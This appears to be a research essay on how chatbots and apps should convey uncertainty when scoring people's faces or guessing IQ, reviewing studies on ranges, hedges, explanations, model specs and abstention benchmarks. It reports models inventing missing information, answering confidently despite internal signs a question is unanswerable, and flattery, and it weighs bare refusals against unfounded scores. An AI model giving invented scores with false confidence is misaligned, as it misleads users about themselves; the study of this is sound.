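Scientists and officials often leave out margins of error for fear of losing the public's trust. To see whether the fear is justified, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, had 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. These are the average ratings on seven-point scales:

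| What people saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

People noticed the uncertainty in the range, but the drop in trust was small enough to be due to chance. Across all four of the team's online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a sentence lowered it by 0.55. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found similar results with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

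The effect was also weak outside the laboratory. On the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers rated an article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the figure seem a little less certain but had no detectable effect on trust.

This result is good news for a statistics office, whose figures deserve most of the trust they get. It is discouraging for face scores, because an app could add a margin of error and keep nearly all of its users' trust, whether or not its scores deserve it.

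When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people also found the number about as uncertain as before. Most readers probably don't know what counts as a wide margin for unemployment or on a beauty scale, so "6.3, plus or minus 0.8" and "6.3, plus or minus 2" might make much the same impression.

Words like "estimated" and "around" had even less effect. Readers found "an estimated 116,000" no more uncertain than "116,000", and "around 101,000" no more uncertain than "101,000". Showing "about 6" instead of 6.3 in an app would be more honest, but users might not take "about" as a warning.

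### Hedges in a chatbot's answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three groups also saw an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems").

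When the AI didn't hedge, people gave its wrong answer 67% of the time. That fell to 60% with impersonal hedges and 52% with first-person ones. People who had no AI made the same mistakes 35% of the time, so the first-person hedges prevented a little under half of the extra errors. They did not make people less accurate on the questions the AI got right.

The advantage of "I'm not sure" over "it's not clear" is less certain. The two hedged groups didn't differ reliably in how often they agreed with the AI. Agreement fell more with the impersonal "it's not clear" (from 85% for unhedged answers to 71% for hedged ones) than with the first-person "I'm not sure" (from 80% to 73%). First-person hedges made people less keen to use the system again, which gives a company a reason to avoid them.

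Kim and colleagues also asked participants why the AI had sounded unsure. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought it had been unable to answer that particular question, for example because its sources conflicted. A few thought it wanted to avoid blame. If people interpret hedges on face scores in the same way, the boy who reads "I'm not sure, but I'd say 6.3" will think this selfie was hard to score, and he might take a better one.

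Strong hedges reduce reliance much more than weak ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

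That 4% is far below the 73% agreement with first-person hedged answers in the medical experiment, but agreement also counts people who reached the AI's answer on their own. The medical answers also followed the hedge with several lines of information and links to sources, which may have outweighed it.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. A chatbot could do better by hedging only when its answer is likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) explored this with exam and trivia questions in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its own answer.

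The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60.

The researchers then showed 179 people answers with wording that ranged from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. They later analysed only the answers whose wording matched that confidence. For these answers, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This result only simulates the effect of a chatbot that consistently matches its wording to its confidence, because no participant used one.

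On the exam questions, participants also chose answers themselves, and matched wording didn't make their choices more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Someone who learns that a chatbot is unsure of their IQ is in a similar position, though they can still decline to believe the number.

People also trusted long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, more than a nine-word statement of the answer and the model's confidence. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A page of commentary under a face score could likewise cancel out a short hedge at the top.

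Matching has a deeper problem when the answer is a score of a person. Researchers check a model's confidence by sorting its answers into groups and calculating, for each group:

calibration error = | average confidence − share of answers that are right |

A model that is 80% confident in a group of trivia answers should get about 80% of them right. A face score of 6.3 has no correct answer to check it against, so the model's confidence can't be compared with its accuracy. Similarly, if a model estimating someone's IQ gave the reply "127" a probability of 95%, that would only describe how likely it is to write that number. If a developer matched the wording to that probability, the chatbot would say it was sure of the IQ of someone who had not been tested.

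### Disclaimers

There is less evidence on general disclaimers, such as "AI can make mistakes" under every reply. They can work only if people notice and remember them. Kim and colleagues put their hedges inside the answers partly because users might overlook a warning placed elsewhere, but they didn't test whether users do.

The closest evidence covers a broader group of remedies than ranges, hedges and warnings. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments by Jessica Bo and colleagues on ways to correct people's reliance on a language model's advice. The remedies reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

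A fixed disclaimer probably has the same weakness. It appears under both right and wrong answers, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

But showing the same warning with every score is appropriate when all of an app's scores share a fault. If an app has no valid basis for any of its intelligence scores, users have no good ones to pick out and should trust all of them less. A disclaimer would suit this case if it named the fault and the rest of the page didn't contradict it. FaceAnalysis fails the second condition because it has a disclaimer but also promises objectivity.

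A researcher could test a disclaimer by showing it to a random half of an app's users, asking all of them a day later what they remember, and comparing how much the two groups believe their scores.

### Explanations

Palod and colleagues gave people difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew some science but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. They were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, and the other four each saw one addition to it: the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

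The researchers defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was lowest (40.9%) when people saw arguments for and against an answer, and highest (47.3%) when they saw no explanation. The researchers also write that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but this contradicts their own figures, in which false trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with no explanation.

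How often people accepted wrong answers is clearer evidence against one-sided arguments. They accepted a wrong answer 58% of the time after reading only an argument in its favour, 54% with no explanation and 47% after reading arguments on both sides. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point gap between no explanation and arguments on both sides has a standard error of about 7 points. The benefit of hearing both sides is plausible but could easily be chance.

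A larger experiment gives better evidence that one-sided explanations do harm. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read an explanation from a language model told to justify the AI's answer.

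| Help for checking | Share of all answers accepted | Share of wrong answers accepted (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the groups' average acceptance and accuracy, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The explanations saved time, but people who read them missed more than half of the errors. They also had more trust in the AI that produced the answers, even though they trusted the explanations no more than other people trusted the article or the paragraphs.

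Paragraphs from the source helped because people could check the answer against them. A list of facial angles under a 6.3 looks similar but works more like the AI explanation. The boy can confirm the angle of his jaw, but he has no way to check that it makes him a 6.3.

Explaining how a system works can also raise trust in some people and lower it in others, as the highlighted words in Springer and Whittaker's mood meter did. One participant who saw the highlighting concluded that the meter "was measuring words i used and rated them almost correctly". The program did score words, but the comment suggests that seeing how a system works can convince someone that it measured something, whether or not the result reflects much about their mood.

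### Judging first

A designer can also change when people see an AI's advice, rather than how it is worded. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked people to pick the ingredient in a pictured meal that contributed the most carbohydrate and to choose a replacement. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, after waiting 30 seconds, or if they clicked a button.

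When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were immediately shown its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who faced one of the three obstacles. The obstacles raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without AI found it 49% of the time, so the obstacles only partly undid the harm.

The analysis covered 199 people, and the effects of the three obstacles didn't differ reliably. The experiment therefore supports slowing people down in general more than having them judge first. The benefit appeared mainly among people who enjoy hard thinking. In one version without obstacles, showing the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever its confidence was low made no reliable difference.

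*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, March 2026) found that judging first had the opposite effect. Its 298 participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. An AI also predicted each outcome and was wrong about four students. Half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and half made a first decision before seeing it.

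In the researchers' model, judging first multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6. Someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong predictions would accept 61% of them. Judging first had no overall effect on trust ratings, so the ratings didn't reveal the problem. The correlation between people's trust and their agreement with the AI was only 0.25.

Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. Buçinca and colleagues gave people about ten ingredients to choose from and a bonus for the best performer, while Spillner and colleagues gave them two options and a fixed payment. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to advice about it. Writing down a first answer may also have made people notice how often the AI agreed with them. Spillner and colleagues also cite a study in which veterinary radiologists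 agreed with an AI less often when they judged first, so the effect may depend on expertise.

Neither experiment shows what would happen if users rated themselves before seeing a score. In the kidney experiments, people who had just made ten choices weren't swayed by an AI's false statement about their priorities, which suggests that forming a view first might protect users. But people who saw only the mood meter's gauge judged its accuracy by whether it matched their own view, so someone who writes down a 4 and then gets a 4 might take the match as confirmation.

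### What a range takes for granted

A range describes error around a quantity. An app that rates the boy's attractiveness "6.3, plus or minus 0.8" shows that its score may be wrong by most of a point, but it still presents his attractiveness as something it has measured. A range makes sense for unemployment because some number of people really are out of work, and officials have a method for estimating it.

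A caution about a score can convey at least three different messages:

| Message | Example | What the user can still believe |
|---|---|---|
| The score is noisy | "Another selfie could get anything from 5.5 to 7.1." | The app measures something, but roughly. |
| Raters disagree | "Of 60 people, 32 gave this photo a 3 out of 5 and 23 gave it a 4." | The score summarises real opinions. |
| There was no measurement | "You haven't taken an IQ test, so this number is a guess." | Nothing about their IQ. |

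Users can't tell from a plus-or-minus sign which kind of uncertainty it describes. If the app showed the range of 3.2 to 3.5 around the average from the boy's invented panel, someone might mistake it for the spread of ratings and think nearly everyone agreed about his face, when the ratings ran from 2 to 5.

Even a range wide enough to sound modest can overstate what a chatbot knows. Suppose a chatbot that has learned nothing about a user's intelligence estimates their IQ as "127, plus or minus 30". That range runs from 97 to 157, so it excludes the roughly 42% of people with an IQ below 97, though the chatbot has no evidence that the user isn't one of them.

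If the chat contained no information, the best estimate for every user would be 100, with the general population's 95% range of about 71 to 129. Widening the range around 127 therefore leaves the main error in place, because the evidence doesn't support centring it there. Even a correct range might not convey the uncertainty, because people paid little attention to width in the unemployment experiment.

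The objection is stronger when a weak measurement exists. Developers of a network that predicts extraversion from selfies could show an accurate range for a person's score beside the range for people in general. Users could then see that the photo had barely narrowed the range.

The range experiments by van der Bles, Kerr and their colleagues tested only the message that a number is noisy. The hedging experiments tested a related message, that an answer might be wrong, which assumes that a right answer exists. Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against come closest to showing disagreement, but they concerned exam problems with one correct solution. None of these researchers told people that raters disagreed about them or that a score was not based on any measurement.

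Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a number from "indirect uncertainty", which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it, and leave the second kind to future research. They also suggest that a numerical range may sound precise enough that people don't take the admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. If they are right, adding a margin of error to an invented score could make it more convincing, because it would look as if a statistician had calculated it.

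A researcher could test this by giving adults the same invented score on a harmless trait in one of four versions: alone, with a range, with a spread of raters' opinions, or with a statement that nothing was measured. Before learning about the deception, participants would say how much they believed the score and make a choice it was relevant to. If the range lowered belief as much as the statement did, the difference in what the two messages mean would matter less in practice. The statement might also fail, because people who have seen a number may keep using it as a starting point even after learning that it has no basis.

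## What should a model say when no valid measurement underlies a score?

If people keep using a number after learning that it has no basis, a chatbot should explain that it has no basis before giving it, or decline to give one. Two requests show how hard this is to do well. In one, a 15-year-old boy uploads his selfie and types "rate my face out of 10". In the other, a woman who has used a chatbot for a year asks it, "What is my IQ from our chats?"

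Nobody has run an experiment comparing all the possible replies, so the judgments below about what users would conclude are predictions, based partly on the research into hedges, ranges and verdicts about oneself.

### Six possible replies

| Kind of reply | To the boy | To the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't rate people's looks." | "I can't help with that." |
| Answer in words | "You have a friendly smile." | "You write clearly and learn quickly." |
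| Give a coarse category | "Above average." | "Above average." |
| Give a number and name what it estimates | "Strangers rating this photo would give it about 6." | "On an IQ test you'd get about 120." |
| Give a number with a range | "6, give or take 1." | "120, give or take 15." |
| Say that nothing was measured and offer something else | "I have no way to measure that, whoever is in the photo. I can see that half your face is in shadow, so try facing the window." | "Our chats didn't test your IQ, so any number would be made up. A psychologist can give you a proper test." |

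A bare refusal leaves users to guess the reason. The boy may decide that he is too ugly to rate, and the woman may think that a company rule is hiding a number the model has worked out. One model in the pilot by Grandas and colleagues explained its refusal by saying that ratings can be harmful, but that explanation suggests that a rating exists and is unfavorable.

Praise avoids false precision, but someone who has just asked for a score will probably translate the praise into a number. The boy could easily take "a friendly smile" as a polite way of saying 4. A category such as "above average" is clearer, but it implies that the chatbot has compared him with other people, which it hasn't.

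Saying what the number estimates helps if someone has checked that the model can estimate it. Otherwise it makes things worse, because "on an IQ test you'd get about 120" makes the number seem as trustworthy as a result from a test the user hasn't taken. Giving a range has the same problem, since a range describes the error around a measurement and no measurement was made.

Only the last of the six replies is true in both cases without further research, but it can still mislead. The woman might conclude that nobody can measure IQ, so the reply should mention the proper test. The boy might think the chatbot is sparing his feelings, which is why the reply includes the words "whoever is in the photo".

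A model can truthfully say that declining to score a face reveals nothing about that face only if the model declines equally often for attractive and unattractive faces. Suppose it declines to score 90% of unattractive faces but only 30% of attractive ones. A boy who thought he was equally likely to be in either group should raise his estimate that he is unattractive from 50% to 75% when the model declines to score his face.

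### Four questions to settle before giving a number

A model, or the developer who writes its instructions, could choose among these replies by working through four questions in order.

1. *Is there a construct?* "How confident am I?" has several meanings, and until the user picks one there is nothing to score.
2. *Is there a criterion?* Age, IQ and the first impression a photo makes all have one. Without a criterion, the model can at most offer an opinion and call it that.
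3. *Does this model have evidence of its own error?* Somebody must have compared its answers with the criterion, for people and photos like these. If nobody has, the model should say that nothing was measured and point to the criterion.
4. *Does the use need a number?* A website that checks ages does. Someone choosing between two profile pictures only needs to know which is better.

Chatbots asked to score a person will usually fail at the third question. Some evidence exists about faces, but it goes out of date as models change. Grandas and colleagues tested GPT-5.3, and OpenAI has since moved ChatGPT to GPT-6, whose scores could be higher, lower or less consistent.

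If a request passes all four, the size of the error determines how many digits to show. A simple rule is to round to a step no finer than the typical error. Rounding adds a little error of its own:

error after rounding = √(error before² + step² ÷ 12)

Rounding to a step equal to the typical error increases the total error by only 4%. The network trained on SCUT-FBP5500 had a typical error of about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale. Rounding its scores to whole numbers would raise that to 0.76, so the decimal added almost no accuracy. For an age estimate with a typical error of 3 years, rounding to the nearest 5 raises the error to 3.3 years. The rule assumes that the developer has already corrected any consistent bias, such as scoring everyone too high.

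| Request | Where the questions lead | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Age, from a tested algorithm | It passes all four if the use needs a number | "About 25" |
| A photo's first impression, from a network tested against raters | It passes all four if the user wants the panel's view | "Our raters would give this photo about 6" |
| A photo's first impression, from an untested chatbot | It fails at the third | No score, but comments on light and angle |
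| IQ from chats | It fails at the third | No score, and directions to a proper test |
| "How confident am I?" | It fails at the first | A question about what the user means |

The order matters because the fourth question is the easiest to answer and people tend to ask it first. An app's designer knows the screen needs a number, asks the model for one, and may never ask the other three questions.

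### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, called this problem "ungrounded inference", meaning a conclusion about a person that the picture and text don't justify. When early versions were asked what advice they would give a woman in a photo, they talked about body weight and body positivity. OpenAI trained the released model to refuse such requests. Its 2024 card for GPT-4o applied the term to voices, and listed intelligence, personality and attractiveness among the things a model shouldn't infer from a recording. The model was supposed to refuse to judge a speaker's intelligence, but could give a hedged answer about their accent.

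OpenAI (2025) gave more general rules in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It told models to use round numbers, words like "about" and, where appropriate, ranges for quantities they are unsure of. For example, if asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, a model could answer "over 100" or "100-150", but "127" would be a violation.

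That rule suits quantities for which estimates exist. The guessed IQ is closer to another example in the same document, the MD5 hash. This is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text, and a model can't work it out by intuition. If asked for the hash of "gremlin", the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that calculates hashes. In the document, giving a wrong string is a violation even after "I believe it's", though a milder one than giving it with no hedge. Although a chat contains some clues to ability and the word "gremlin" gives no usable clue to its hash, the sensible answer in both cases is to name the procedure that would produce the result.

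OpenAI also ranked a hedged right answer above no answer, and no answer above a hedged wrong one. Whether a model should guess therefore depends on how often its guesses would be right. The IQ predictions from Facebook likes, with their typical error of 13.8 points, would fall within 5 points of someone's real score only 28% of the time. Under OpenAI's ranking, a chatbot that could do no better should usually not guess.

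A different rule applies to judgments of faces. When a user asks for an opinion, OpenAI wanted the model to present its answer as subjective rather than express uncertainty. This is right insofar as "I'm not sure, but 6.3" wrongly implies that a correct score exists. OpenAI also wanted the model not to flatter or tell white lies, even to make someone feel better.

The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values is honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and that OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance. The species and hash examples are therefore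 best read as a record of the company's thinking in 2025. Two later changes are relevant to the woman's question. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), in August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A question about "my IQ from our chats" rests on the unsupported premise that the chats reveal an IQ.

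In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the October text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. He says new pages on context tell the model to adapt to a user's history without overgeneralising from it. He also quotes a passage in which OpenAI asks the model to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information", and not only what the user seems to want immediately. The boy wants a number, but he might not if he learned that it would measure nothing. The model can tell him that and let him decide.

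Anthropic approaches the matter through general principles. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). There, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to convey more confidence than they have. It also rules out telling white lies and deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements. That last principle would cover answering "127" and adding a disclaimer, if the model expected the user to believe the number anyway. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

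None of these documents describes what models reliably do. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests the company built to measure how well the models follow it.

Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a notice from 29 October that GPT-6 in ChatGPT would become less flattering for people who use the free plan or the cheap Go plan, or who aren't signed in. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. If flattery raises face scores, which nobody has tested, the same selfie might now get a higher score on a more expensive plan.

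### Can models recognise a question they can't answer?

A model can use the four questions only if it notices when the answer to one of them is no. Researchers call declining to give a definite answer *abstention*. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. In one of these, the model is asked how much of a drug to give a dog that was prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but isn't told the dog's weight.

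The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions whose answers nobody knows to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Within the same family, larger models did no better than smaller ones. The best model overall, Qwen 2.5, still had trouble with questions that were subjective, lacked necessary information or contained a false assumption.

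Two models trained to reason step by step were worse at abstaining than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, and often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning expressed more doubt than their final answers did. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training is responsible, because rewarding definite correct answers pushes models towards sounding definite.

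*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports evidence that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to indicate this in their answers. If the same holds when models score people, a chatbot that replies "127" might have some internal signal that it has no basis for the number, and training could teach it to act on that signal.

A simpler remedy also helped. Kirichenko and colleagues gave models a standing instruction that described when they shouldn't answer. Both kinds of model then abstained more often, without a significant rise in needless abstentions. The researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness, but a developer can easily write an instruction such as "don't estimate IQ, because nothing here measures it."

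"Rate my face" resembles the benchmark's subjective questions, and "What is my IQ from our chats?" resembles its questions that lack context, since the model could answer if the woman supplied a test result. Models did poorly on both kinds, which is a reason to expect them to do poorly when asked to score a person. But the researchers used written questions and no selfies, and they tested models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI retired one of the two best performers, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in February 2026. We can't infer from these figures how often GPT-6 would invent an IQ.

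Their definition of abstention is also too broad for this purpose. It includes answers that express uncertainty or add caveats, so "I can't be sure, but I'd guess 127" could count as a success, even though it would mislead someone who remembers the 127 and forgets the caveat. A benchmark for scores of people would have to record separately whether the reply contained a number, said that nothing was measured, and offered a way to find out. It would also need to include requests that a model should answer, such as predicting how a tested panel would rate a photo. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would get full marks.

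### Does refusing protect anyone?

The case for refusing to give a score is that a number can do damage that an explanation can't undo. Users who already think they are ugly are the most likely to believe a low score, and the chatbot can't identify them in advance. The argument is stronger for teenagers. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. They call for clearer boundaries and less exposure to potentially harmful content.

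The case against refusing is that the user will ask another tool instead. Face-rating apps are easy to download, and if a general chatbot says "I can't rate people's looks", the user may turn to something as harsh as Looksmaxxing GPT.

This disagreement is largely about one number, the share of refused users who go elsewhere. If the average harm of a worse app is *k* times the harm of the chatbot's own score, and a share *s* of refused users switch to it, refusing reduces harm when:

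*s* × *k* < 1

If a face-rating app does three times as much harm as a score from the model, refusing to give a score helps as long as fewer than a third of users switch to the app. Nobody has measured how much more harm the apps do or how many users would switch. A company could estimate the switching rate by giving a random half of its adult users a refusal and the other half a score, then asking both groups a week later whether they had tried a face-rating app.

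Respect for a user's autonomy is a reason to answer a request for a score, but it doesn't require the model to produce a measurement it doesn't have. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends having models follow instructions even when some people would disagree with the result, because the company values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom. An adult who wants a chatbot's opinion of his haircut is entitled to ask for it, but he can't make a free choice about a score if he misunderstands what it is.

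A model can do something other than refuse or give a score, though much of this dispute assumes it can't. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user shared a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asked what the pill was for. Guessing ibuprofen was a violation, and so was "I can't answer that." The model was supposed to say that it couldn't read the label and ask for the name. The equivalent for the boy is to say that a score isn't available and ask what he wants the photo for. If it is for a profile picture, the model can comment on the shadow across his face. If he says he thinks he's ugly, the conversation should be about that. Some users would still leave for an app that gives them a number, but the model would have told them why it didn't give one.

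### Is a requested opinion only play?

People ask chatbots to rate their faces, outfits and cats, and many of them are joking. Treating every request as a psychological assessment would be tiresome. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a model may invent government statistics for a satirical article, because it isn't lying if the user doesn't have "a reasonable expectation of truth". Someone who asks a model to play a sarcastic pirate and rate their selfie doesn't expect the truth either.

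A user's expectations can change after the model gives a score. A teenager who asks for a rating as a joke may take it seriously when he gets a 4. If he replies "What would fix it?" or "be honest", he has begun to treat the score as a finding, and the model should say plainly that it wasn't one.

Calling the score an opinion doesn't fully solve this. A friend who says "I'd give you a 7" is the authority on how she reacts to your face. A chatbot's "I'd give you a 7" sounds the same, but a second run on the same photo might well produce a 6. If the model gives a playful number, "ask me again and you may get a different one" would be more informative than "this is just my opinion".

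An IQ estimate is harder to excuse as play, because IQ is measured by a real test. People use their results to decide whether to apply for a course or give up on one. A model could give an obviously silly answer or decline to give a figure. Answering "127, just for fun" is worse than either, because the number looks exactly like a real score and users are more likely to forget the disclaimer than the number.

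### How much can a short answer claim?

The most common suggestion for reporting scores honestly is to round them. "About 120" implies less precision than "127" and matches how careful people talk, but a rounded guess may be more persuasive because it sounds modest.

Part of the disagreement disappears if we measure how much an answer claims by the share of people it could still describe. IQ scores follow a bell curve, so the shares are easy to calculate:

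| Answer | Share of people it could describe |
|---|---|
| "127" | 0.5% |
| "Gifted", meaning 130 or more | 2% |
| "About 120", meaning 115 to 125 | 11% |
| "120, give or take 15" | 36% |
| "Above average" | 50% |
| "I don't know" | 100% |

Calling someone "gifted" claims more than putting their IQ at "about 120", even though it contains no number. Replacing numbers with words can therefore make a reply less honest if the words are strong. Even "above average" places the person in the top half of the population, a claim for which the chatbot has no evidence. Only a reply that gives no estimate avoids making a claim about the person's ability.

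Without a measurement, rounding a score makes it less falsely precise, but the score is still unfounded. A rounded score may be better than "127" if the model is going to answer anyway, but that doesn't justify giving one.

### What an app adds to the answer

An app can remove the hedge from a model's reply and add false precision before the user sees the score. Suppose the model writes, "I can't measure this, but strangers might give the photo about 6." The app's software could extract the 6, multiply it by ten, adjust it for the angle of the jaw and display 62.8 on a dial.

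The developer can also stop the model from writing the hedge. In the 2025 Spec, the advice on expressing uncertainty was a guideline, the lowest level of authority, and Mowshowitz describes guidelines in the new version as weak defaults that context can override. A developer's explicit instructions could override even the rule against lying. OpenAI expected models to comply "without trying to police the truth", and warned that using their output to mislead people might break its usage policies. Whoever built the app is then mainly responsible for being honest with the boy.

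Those policies may go further. OpenAI's October 2025 version barred customers from using its services to evaluate or classify people by their personal traits or biometric data. That wording seems to cover a face-rating app, although the rule sits among privacy protections and mentions social scoring, so OpenAI may not have had people who rate their own selfies in mind.

Some requirements for the app follow from the four questions. It should show no more digits than the model's tested error justifies, and describe what the number estimates right next to it. Users share screenshots, so the description has to be in the part of the screen they are likely to keep when they crop. A dial or progress bar needs to represent a real scale, since people rated even a randomly moving gauge as fairly accurate.

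Programs often require a model to reply in a fixed format, and if the "score" field accepts only a number, the model has to put one there. The developer should allow the field to be empty and design a screen for that case. Anyone can test this without seeing the code by uploading a picture of a teapot. If the app returns 5.8, it has no way of saying that it can't give a score.

An app can also mislead users by storing its first score for a photo and showing it again whenever they upload the same photo. The rating will look perfectly consistent even if the model would have scored it differently the second time. There are good reasons to store results, such as saving money, but the developer should test repeatability on fresh runs and shouldn't present the stored score as proof that the rating is stable.
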